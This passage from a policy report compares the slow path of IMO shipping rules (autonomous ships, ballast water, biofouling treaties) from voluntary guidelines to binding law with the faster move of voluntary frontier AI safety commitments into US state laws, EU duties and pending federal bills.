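The dates have moved several times. IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 105), 20-29 April 2022* (2022) gives the first plan, IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee* (2024) the first revision, MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code* the next revision, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) the current dates.

| Plan | Voluntary code adopted | Mandatory code in force | Time between the two |
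|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Second half of 2024 | January 2028 | 3 to 3.5 years |
| May 2024 | May 2025 | January 2032 | About 6.5 years |
| December 2024 | May 2026 | January 2032 | About 5.5 years |
| May 2026 | Done in May 2026 | January 2032 | About 5.5 years |

The voluntary code arrived about a year and a half later than first planned, and the target for the mandatory one has slipped by four years. Since 2024 that target has stayed fixed while the voluntary code was delayed further, which has shortened the trial. The committee still intends to start drafting the mandatory code in 2028. It had hoped to agree a framework for the trial in the first half of 2026 but moved this to December, which would leave one to two years to gather evidence. Few crewless or remotely operated ships are in service, so even a well-run trial may produce little data.

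The working group ran out of time in May before it could discuss the framework, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee invited proposals for its December 2026 session, where a new working group was due to write the framework and a reporting form. Norway and others had suggested drawing on trials of earlier IMO rules. One Sea, an industry association, wanted standardised data and strict deadlines.

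Planning a trial made the voluntary code easier to finish, because delegates could postpone difficult questions. They deferred to the trial a Saudi proposal on how people interact with automated systems. They also left each flag State free to treat a remote control centre as part of a ship's bridge, which affects who must keep watch and where. One delegation objected that nobody had enough experience to decide this. Delegates will have to return to these questions when they draft the mandatory code, and by then some countries and companies may have committed to a particular answer.

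#### What fixed dates can secure

Target dates keep a subject on the agenda. The committee has assigned six sub-committees to help with the autonomous ships code, and the working group had to justify extending the deadline for its work to 2030. Because the committee has already said that mandatory rules should follow the voluntary ones, it is harder to argue that voluntary rules are enough, and shipbuilders can prepare for the mandatory ones. On biofouling, supporters of a treaty first had to convince others that voluntary rules were not enough, and MEPC approved work on binding rules almost fourteen years after adopting its first guidelines.

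But the dates don't oblige any government to vote for the mandatory code. They are part of the committee's own work plan, which the committee can change at any session. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* describes the mandatory stage as something the IMO hopes for, which fairly describes its legal status. The IMO's climate rules also had target dates, and the first compliance period in the latest outline would not begin until January 2030.

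The IMO can set a date for entry into force here because tacit acceptance applies to SOLAS amendments, but it couldn't do the same for a standalone biofouling treaty.

Target dates also don't ensure that the rules will be good. One view in the May 2026 discussion was that the 2030 target for adoption should not take precedence over the quality of the mandatory code. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested entry into force in 2036. The working group accepted that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, acknowledging that it might have to revisit that date. If the IMO moved entry into force to 2036, the code would become binding eight years later than first planned and almost ten years after the voluntary version took effect.

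## How long a maritime treaty takes to bind and to be enforced

If states adopt a biofouling treaty in 2029, it will probably enter into force between about 2036 and 2045, judging by the three most similar IMO treaties. Full enforcement could take another decade. The fourth premise is that a wait this long is tolerable. Whether it is depends partly on what causes the wait and who is harmed in the meantime.

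### From adoption to the first inspection

After adoption, each government decides whether to join the treaty. Joining usually means asking parliament to ratify the text and then writing the rules into national law.

The treaty enters into force only after enough states have joined and their registers together hold a minimum share of the world's merchant fleet, measured by gross tonnage, which reflects the internal volume of ships. The tonnage condition prevents countries with few ships from bringing a treaty into force that most of the fleet's flag States have not accepted. Once both conditions are met, a fixed waiting period gives governments and shipowners time to prepare.

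| Treaty | States needed | Share of world tonnage needed | Adopted | Conditions met | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-fouling systems | 25 | 25% | October 2001 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Ballast water | 30 | 35% | February 2004 | September 2016 | September 2017 |
| Ship recycling | 15 | 40% | May 2009 | June 2023 | June 2025 |

Before the ship recycling treaty could take effect, the states joining it also needed enough combined capacity to scrap ships. A few countries do most of this work, so some of them had to join.

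The tonnage requirement can be harder to meet than the required number of states. By the time the ballast water treaty reached the required 35 per cent of world tonnage, 52 states had joined, 22 more than it needed. Much of the world's fleet is registered in a few states, so their decisions can determine when a treaty enters into force. Panama's ratification completed the conditions for the anti-fouling treaty, but Panama joined the ballast water treaty only after other states had met its conditions.

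Once a treaty is in force, new ships normally have to comply immediately, while existing ships often have until a scheduled survey or dry-docking. The flag State surveys each ship and issues a certificate, or authorises a classification society such as DNV to do so. Inspectors in foreign ports check the certificate and, if they have doubts, the ship itself.

IMO treaties usually require port States to give ships from countries outside the treaty "no more favourable treatment". An owner therefore can't escape the rules by registering a ship in a country that has not joined, unless the ship also avoids the ports of countries that have.

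### Tacit acceptance speeds up amendments

States can amend an existing treaty by tacit acceptance much faster than they can bring a new one into force. Under this procedure, a government's silence counts as consent. Allen's *Revisiting the Thames Formula* explains that IMO members began adding it to their main treaties in the late 1970s because amending them had been so difficult. Under the older rules, a government could hold up an amendment by doing nothing.

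MEPC used the procedure in spring 2026 for a set of MARPOL amendments, one of which limits air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic. According to IMO, parties will be deemed to have accepted the amendments on 1 March 2027. Objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's tonnage, would prevent this. The amendments would take effect on 1 September 2027, sixteen months after adoption. Russia reserved its position on the North-East Atlantic limits and the United States on new rules about access to fuel data, but neither reservation halts the process.

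Tacit acceptance counts a party's silence as consent. A new treaty has no parties yet, so each government has to act before it is bound. Once a biofouling treaty is in force, tacit acceptance could help states tighten its technical rules. Negotiators could start with a fouling limit that many governments accept and lower it as cleaning improves.

The procedure does not help an amendment get adopted, and may make adoption harder. Objecting after adoption achieves little unless many other governments also object, so a government that opposes an amendment has good reason to fight its adoption. This may be one reason the dispute over the Net-Zero Framework was so fierce.

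### The ballast water treaty after 2004

The ballast water treaty, which most resembles the planned biofouling treaty, also began with guidelines. The IMO first issued them in 1991 and expanded them in 1993 and 1997. Their main advice was to exchange ballast water in the open ocean, where harbour species are unlikely to survive.

The 2004 treaty allowed exchange as an interim method but also set a limit on living organisms in the water a ship discharges. Each cubic metre must contain fewer than ten viable organisms measuring 50 micrometres or more, with separate limits for smaller organisms and certain bacteria. Most ships need a treatment system to meet this standard, typically one that filters the water and then disinfects it with ultraviolet light or chlorine. Few such systems were on the market in 2004, and governments hesitated to make their shipowners buy expensive equipment that might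 not work.

Ratification took so long that the treaty's original timetable expired before the treaty took effect. The 2004 text allowed the last group of existing ships to rely on ballast water exchange until 2016, a year before the treaty entered into force. In July 2017, MEPC gave existing ships until a scheduled survey to meet the discharge standard, with a final deadline of 8 September 2024. That deadline fell more than 20 years after adoption and 33 years after the first guidelines.

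At the same session, MEPC set up a trial period for the treaty, which the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping divides into three stages: gathering data, analysing it and reviewing the treaty. During the trial, port States are not supposed to penalise a ship solely because its discharge exceeds the limit, provided the crew have maintained and used approved equipment correctly. They can still detain a ship if its treatment system is broken or its certificate is missing.

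The review was due to finish by the end of 2026. In spring 2026, MEPC approved draft amendments to the treaty but could not complete the related changes to the code for approving treatment systems. BIMCO (2026) expected both sets of amendments to take effect together, so a delay to the code could prolong the trial. DNV forecast that the trial would end in spring 2028, assuming that MEPC would adopt the treaty amendments in late 2026. ICS expects it to end around autumn 2028, with stricter enforcement to follow. Even if the trial ends in spring 2028, 24 years will have passed since the treaty was adopted.

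A biofouling treaty may get a trial period too. The IMO has already agreed to one for ship recycling, according to Lloyd's Register's *Significant outcomes from MEPC 83*.

### What inspectors found in 2025

From September to November 2025, port inspectors in several regions ran a joint campaign on ballast water. The Paris MoU, an agreement among 27 mostly European maritime authorities, organised it with the Tokyo MOU, its 22-member Asia-Pacific counterpart. gCaptain's *Tokyo and Paris MoUs Launch Joint Inspection Campaign on Ballast Water Management* lists the main checks as certificates, management plans, record-keeping and the crew's knowledge of procedures. Inspectors could give the crew a deadline to correct a fault, or detain the ship if the fault was serious.

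Inspectors in the Asia-Pacific region carried out 6,930 campaign inspections and detained 30 ships over ballast water, or 0.43 per cent, according to Tokyo MOU's *Preliminary Results of the CIC on Ballast Water Management, 2004* (2026). In the Mediterranean, the Med MoU (2026) counted 20 such detentions in 1,213 inspections, or 1.6 per cent. The Mediterranean rate is almost four times as high, perhaps because of older ships, stricter inspectors or both.

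The ships' paperwork was mostly in order. The Abuja MoU's *Report of the Concentrated Inspection Campaign (RCIC 2025)*, which covers West and Central Africa, records 601 ships with a valid certificate and none that lacked a required one.

The equipment was less reliable. In the Asia-Pacific region, a treatment system that didn't work was the most common fault and the most common reason for detention. Inspectors found about 24 faults per 100 inspections on ships under each of the three most frequently inspected flags (Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands). The share of ships with a fault may be lower, since one ship can have several. The Paris MoU (2026) likewise found "a distinct gap between formal compliance and practical operational effectiveness".

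IMarEST (2026), a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, reports that 96 per cent of faults were too minor to justify detention. It also reports that 29 per cent of all faults concerned record books, 27 per cent treatment systems, 19 per cent management plans and 16 per cent crew training. A missing entry in a record book may be harmless or may conceal an untreated discharge.

Routine inspections probably miss many faults. Inspectors in the Asia-Pacific region recorded three times as many ballast water faults in 2025 as in 2024, according to World Ports' *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*. The actual number of faults is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so most of the increase probably came from inspectors looking harder.

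None of the listed checks measured the organisms in the discharged water, so the campaign can't confirm or refute the SGS manager's claim that 30 per cent of vessels miss the discharge standard. But it did help improve the rules. Inspectors' observations showed that the treaty and its equipment code were inconsistent about when owners could install certain systems, and MEPC approved a clarification in spring 2026.

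### Weak flag States and false flags

The reliability of a certificate depends on the authority that issues it. Allen argues that leaving primary enforcement to flag states is the weak point of maritime law, because some states with large open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships, are unable or unwilling to control the ships they register. A register earns fees from shipowners, who can move their ships elsewhere if it becomes too strict. Since 2016 the IMO has required member states to be audited on how well they carry out its treaties, but it can't force them to improve.

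Port States try to discourage shipowners from using poorly performing flags. The Paris MoU (2026) ranks flags on a white, grey and black list, using the number of inspections and detentions over three years. These rankings affect each ship's risk profile, which helps inspectors choose ships to examine. An owner who saves money by choosing a lax register may therefore face more inspections.

A flag's overall record is still a poor predictor of whether an individual ship complies. In the Asia-Pacific campaign, 26 of the 30 ships detained over ballast water were in the high-risk category, but most of the flags involved were on the Tokyo MOU's high-performance list.

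Some ships sail under registrations that no government has issued. Both the Paris and Tokyo groups report growing numbers of ships with fraudulent registrations or certificates. Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* also describes certificates extended beyond the limits treaties allow. Inspectors can catch such ships when they call at port, but the Paris MoU acknowledges that port State control has little power over ships that deliberately avoid its members' ports.

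### When a biofouling treaty could take effect

The three earlier treaties give a rough range for how long a biofouling treaty might take. The dates below assume that it is adopted in mid-2029 and takes as long to enter into force as each earlier treaty did. The last column adds the seven years that existing ships had to meet the ballast water discharge standard.

| Earlier treaty | Adoption to entry into force | Biofouling treaty in force | Last existing ships comply |
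|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-fouling systems | 6 years 11 months | Mid-2036 | Mid-2043 |
| Ballast water | 13 years 7 months | Early 2043 | Early 2050 |
| Ship recycling | 16 years 1 month | Summer 2045 | Summer 2052 |

The ballast water pattern gives a date in 2043. Counting only calendar years would give 2042, but that leaves out the extra seven months. States will probably adopt the treaty later than summer 2029, which is only the deadline for a finished draft, and any delay would make every date later by the same amount.

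The seven-year phase-in may be too long for some requirements. A shipowner can prepare a management plan and start a record book without installing anything, so those requirements could apply as soon as the treaty enters into force. Changes to sea chests or other niche areas would take longer.

The range also applies only if the treaty enters into force. The 1977 Torremolinos Convention on the safety of fishing vessels never did, and neither did the 1993 protocol that states adopted to replace it. But a seven-year wait is not unusually short, since IMO treaties on liability for fuel spills and on the removal of wrecks each took a little under eight years.

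Biofouling seems closer to anti-fouling paint than to ballast water in one important respect, because owners can already buy coatings and hire cleaners, whereas ballast water treatment was a new technology in 2004. The main shipowner associations also accept the idea of a treaty. But a treaty that required ports to provide cleaning and waste facilities could deter governments that would have to supply them. The treaty could plausibly enter into force in the late 2030s if negotiators keep those duties modest and set a low tonnage threshold. Otherwise, the 2040s are more likely.

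If biofouling instead followed the ballast water pattern through the end of the trial period, full enforcement would begin in about 2053, or 42 years after the IMO adopted its first biofouling guidelines.

### Three causes of delay

Agreeing on a text, gathering ratifications and catching violators are separate problems, and solving one may not help with the others. For the ballast water and ship recycling treaties, agreeing on the text took the least time.

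| Stage | Ballast water | Ship recycling |
|---|---|---|
| From the decision to draft a treaty to adoption | 6 years | 4 years |
| From adoption to entry into force | 13 years 7 months | 16 years 1 month |
| From entry into force to the end of the trial period | About 11 years, if it ends in 2028 | Trial agreed |

On climate, states have still not agreed a text, although the rules they are negotiating could take effect quickly as an amendment to MARPOL. Gao reports that IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez partly blames the delay on events outside the organisation, citing changes of government, shifting priorities and unexpected conflicts.

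Ratification is slow partly because a government gains little by going first. It has to spend time on legislation and may impose costs on its own shipowners, but it gets no protection from the treaty until enough others join. If every government waits for the others, the treaty can stall even when most of them want it. Negotiators can ease this problem by lowering the thresholds for entry into force, but more flag States may then remain outside when the treaty takes effect, leaving port States to do more of the enforcement.

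Catching violators takes trained inspectors, reliable tests and clear rules on what counts as a breach, and lower thresholds would not provide these. Ballast water inspectors still lack some of them nine years after the treaty entered into force. Biofouling inspectors would at least have the 2023 fouling scale.

### Whether port inspections make up for the slow start

An advocate of the treaty could accept all these delays and still argue that maritime enforcement is strong once port States can detain ships. A detained ship earns nothing and may miss its next cargo, so even a small risk of detention can persuade an owner to comply. Port States also inspect many ships, and the Tokyo MOU's members carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025. Paris MoU members detained ships in 4.18 per cent of their inspections that year and banned 19 ships from their ports.

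The ballast water campaign partly supports this reply. Eight years after the treaty entered into force, nearly every ship inspected in West and Central Africa had the required certificate and management plan, including ships registered in states with little capacity to enforce the rules themselves. Voluntary guidelines could hardly have produced the same result, because they give inspectors no power to detain ships.

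But strict enforcement of paperwork does not guarantee that the equipment works, and the threat of detention has not eliminated serious faults on ships generally. The Paris MoU's detention rate was 4.25 per cent in 2022, 3.81 per cent in 2023 and 4.18 per cent in 2025. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the fleet as a whole may have improved somewhat even if the rate is steady.

Biofouling would be easier to check than ballast water in some ways. Inspectors can see barnacles with a diver or an underwater camera, but they have to sample ballast water and count microscopic organisms. The growth also stays on the hull until someone removes it, while an illegal discharge of ballast water leaves little trace. But underwater inspections are hard to arrange, so inspectors would probably start with the record book and send a diver only if something looked wrong.

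Detention is also poorly suited to biofouling, because keeping a fouled ship in port gives the organisms more time to spread into the harbour. New Zealand usually orders such ships to leave instead, which protects its own waters but may move the risk to the next port. A biofouling treaty would therefore need to let port States refuse entry or require cleaning that captures the material removed, though such cleaning is possible only where the equipment is available.

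Port State control can therefore make a treaty much more effective once it is in force, at least for faults that inspectors can see, but it can't make up for the years lost before then.

### Who bears the harm during the wait

Governments can protect their coasts while they wait for a treaty. A port State can set its own conditions for entry, as New Zealand and California do. From July 2003, the European Union forbade owners to apply toxic anti-fouling paints to ships under its members' flags, five years before the anti-fouling treaty entered into force. But countries without enough inspectors, divers or bargaining power over shipping companies are less able to protect themselves, and they may receive ships that stricter ports have turned away.

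Most of the damage falls on people with no say over how owners maintain their ships, such as fishers, shellfish farmers, and the operators of harbours and water intakes. Careful shipowners lose too, because they remain at a disadvantage during the wait to competitors who neglect their ships' niche areas.

The damage can also be permanent. Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes in the 1980s, probably in ballast water, before the IMO had issued any guidelines on it. Utilities still pay to keep the mussels out of their pipes. A treaty can prevent new arrivals but can't undo an invasion once a species is widespread, so each year of delay may add to what later generations have to pay.

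In shipping, a late treaty is still worth having because rules written in 2029 are unlikely to be obsolete when they take effect. Ships often sail for 25 years or more, and barnacles will still attach to them in the 2040s. The wait is probably tolerable for governments and shipowners, who can use it to prepare, but much less so for a mussel farmer whose bay is invaded by a non-native species in 2035, before the rules apply.

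## Voluntary standards for frontier AI and how far they have become law

AI developers made their first joint safety promises to a government in July 2023. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws requiring part of what companies had promised, so the move from voluntary standards to law has been much faster for AI than at the IMO. The state laws require companies to publish a safety policy but leave out most of the duties that would limit what a company may release.

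### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. They promised, for example, to let outsiders test their models before release and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In October 2023 the G7 issued a code of conduct through its Hiroshima AI process. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

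The Seoul commitments of May 2024 matter most for later law. Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep below it. Twenty companies signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, compares nine sets of rules and proposals.

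Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from Paris that such commitments are a normal first stage of regulation. The argument resembles the one from biofouling, but its precedent is early aviation rather than shipping. In this account, individual companies write policies, governments and industry agree on broad goals, and workable practices become standard. Legislators then codify those practices if too few companies follow them or if they prove inadequate. Wildeford thought the law might add requirements "beyond what companies initially volunteered".

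But Wildeford also doubted that there would be enough time for this sequence with AI. Companies can drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did in 2025 with its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. A company that spends time on safety may lose ground to a rival that doesn't, even if both would be better off moving carefully. Regulators usually learn from accidents, which is a poor method if one accident could be catastrophic.

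### Whether companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and applied it to what all 16 companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. The company may have good security and prefer not to describe it.

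The simplest Seoul promise was to publish a framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, or 60 per cent of the signatories. CSIS cites three assessments of quality:

| Assessment | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Whether companies respected the Seoul commitments | Anthropic B–, other leading developers C or worse |
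| SaferAI ratings | Risk management at companies with published frameworks | "Weak to very weak" throughout, best score 34% |
| AI Safety Index 2025 | Safety and security measures at seven large developers | Three of seven reported substantive testing for large-scale risks such as bioterrorism |

Only the first of these directly measures whether companies kept a promise. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, apply their own standards, so a company could do everything it promised in Seoul and still get a poor mark. Both organisations also want stricter rules. Still, Wang and colleagues used a different method and also found large gaps, so harsh grading alone is unlikely to explain the low marks.

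This evidence is better than the evidence on the biofouling guidelines in one respect, because outsiders did the scoring, while BIMCO had to rely on shipowners who volunteered to describe their own practices. But the AI assessors worked mostly from published documents, and a California inspector who boards a ship can check much more.

### From the Seoul promise to three state laws

California was the first state to turn the promise to publish a safety framework into law, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The Illinois legislature passed S.B. 315 in the weeks before a federal draft bill appeared on 4 June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)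 counts S.B. 315 as enacted by 22 October.

| Step | Date | Months after the Seoul promise |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 0 |
| California S.B. 53 signed | 29 September 2025 | 16 |
| New York RAISE Act signed | December 2025 | 19 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 enacted | Between June and October 2026 | 24 to 29 |

S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, 19 months after Seoul, although CSIS gives the date as January 2027. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, 31 months after Seoul. Each interval is eight months longer if counted from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first policy of this kind.

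Where IMO guidance led to a treaty, five to thirteen years passed between the first guidance and the adopted text. California's AI law is more fairly compared with national biofouling rules, because a state law is much easier to pass than a treaty. New Zealand issued its binding standard in 2014, about three years after the IMO's first guidelines, and gave shipowners another four years to prepare. California took about half as long to pass its AI law and gave companies only three months to prepare.

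#### What the law adds to the promise

S.B. 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing whether every new model could help with biological weapons. Before 2026, the company could have skipped the test and risked only embarrassment. In California, skipping it would now be illegal. But the state enforces the company's own standard and doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so the company can still rewrite its framework to require less testing, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

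AEI defends starting with disclosure on the grounds that AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This is a reasonable argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring an outsider to check the results, because an auditor can use whatever tests are current.

The three laws also cover few companies. California's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and New York uses the same criterion. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed that level, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen others fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anthropic had no model among the three but published a framework to comply with S.B. 53, so the law probably affects more companies in practice than the estimates suggest.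 A developer that achieves dangerous capabilities with less computing power could still fall outside it.

### The EU's voluntary code and the duties behind it

The European Union adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. Negotiators had settled its main terms the previous December, so the Act's binding duties did not come from the Seoul commitments.

Under the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, in addition to meeting the documentation and copyright duties that also apply to smaller models. These four duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold, but the EU's AI Office can extend them to a smaller model it considers risky enough.

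The Act describes these duties broadly. The Code of Practice, which experts finished in July 2025 after consulting companies and other groups, explains how to meet them. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show compliance some other way.

The code is therefore closer to the IMO guidelines on ballast water management plans, which explain an existing treaty, than to the biofouling guidelines. The legal duty came before the code, so the code is not an example of soft law becoming hard law. But it does give legal weight to some practices that used to be voluntary. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found a great deal of overlap between the code and the safety frameworks companies had already published.

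| Date | What applies to general-purpose models in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must also comply |

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to impose them for only four months, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will do so.

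### What legislators dropped

California's legislature had first passed a much stricter bill, S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a report from a group of experts, who recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for employees who report dangers. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the dispute over S.B. 1047.

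| Duty | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | S.B. 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Removed | Yes |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Yes | Added, then removed | Removed | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |

S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, along with copies and modified versions of it. This "kill switch" was among the most disputed parts of the bill. CSIS found no such requirement in any of the newer state bills it examined.

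Outside audits had a more uneven history. California legislators added an audit requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill originally required audits, but it met fierce opposition and the signed law doesn't require them. In both states, a developer only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and Michigan's pending bill includes one too. The EU code also calls for outside evaluation, but it excuses companies that can't find suitable experts or whose model is similar to one already considered safe.

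S.B. 1047 is a demanding baseline for measuring these losses. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found it too burdensome, and EU legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power. The newer bills are also stricter on some points. S.B. 53 lowered the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. It also added loss of control over an AI system to the risks a developer must consider, as New York and Illinois later did.

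#### The promise to hold back a dangerous model

The most important omission from the state laws is a duty to withhold a model that can't be made safe enough, which the companies had promised to do in the Seoul commitments. An early version of the RAISE Act would have made this a legal duty for models in New York, but legislators removed that provision. On this point, the companies had volunteered more than New York or California later required, the reverse of what Wildeford thought might happen.

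In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, and gave access only to a limited group of vetted organisations. CSIS treats this as consistent with the Seoul promise but points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to hold the model back, and that another developer might have released it.

In June, however, the US government used its export control powers to block people who aren't US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The government therefore has some power to restrict a model, but that power comes from laws on foreign access, which barely address how safe a model must be before a company offers it to Americans.

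### What stayed voluntary in Washington

After the Mythos announcement, the White House briefly considered a compulsory review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described a process in which developers would have to prove that certain models were safe. The order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 made review voluntary. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the US law firm Taft, reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about competitiveness and cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

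The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed officials to develop a secret set of tests for a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit.

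*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by Skadden, another law firm, suggests that the voluntary arrangement could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. It could supply a future law with tests and experienced staff. But the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking ability, but if the scheme's rules are secret too, legislators and other developers can learn little from it. The IMO, by contrast, published its biofouling guidelines and asked states to report their experience.

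Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, on AI safety, at the White House on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the agreement calls for four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

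The accord brought back independent audits, which California and New York had removed from their bills, but as a promise rather than a legal requirement. This may help a later law by giving auditors practice and making the cost clearer. Opponents of a law can also cite the accord against it, as opponents of binding rules on underwater noise cited existing guidance at the IMO.

### The federal bills and state law

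Congress can override, or "preempt", state law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that the wording could cover all three state frontier laws. The draft would replace them with a federal regime built on the same core duties. It would also make the Center for AI Standards and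 Innovation, the government's AI testing body, permanent in law.

LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, argued that Congress should reject the draft as written, but that a similar bill with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Obernolte and Trahan then put the frontier AI provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would set one national standard for transparency, audits and the reporting of catastrophic risk, to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

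In September three senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating something stronger, a bill that would make developers design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could also block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. This would come close to making the Seoul promise on dangerous models enforceable. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and nobody had published a text.

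By the end of that month the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

| Proposal | Main duties | Effect on state law | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Federal version of the core state duties | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
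| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | One national standard for transparency, audits and reporting | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled, September 2026 |

On 19 November, after the election, another bipartisan group released only an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). No federal law on frontier AI safety had passed by early December. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Members can reintroduce the same text, but they would have to start the process over. For now, the state laws remain in place.

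### The international level

The one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, did not begin as a voluntary AI safety standard. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened it for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. As with the shipping treaties, signatures were not enough to bring it into force, and a year later it still had too few ratifications.

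The convention would add little to the regulation of frontier models even if it were in force. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, and it leaves each country considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies. It also lets governments exclude national security activities. It doesn't require developers to publish safety frameworks or keep their models below a set level of risk.

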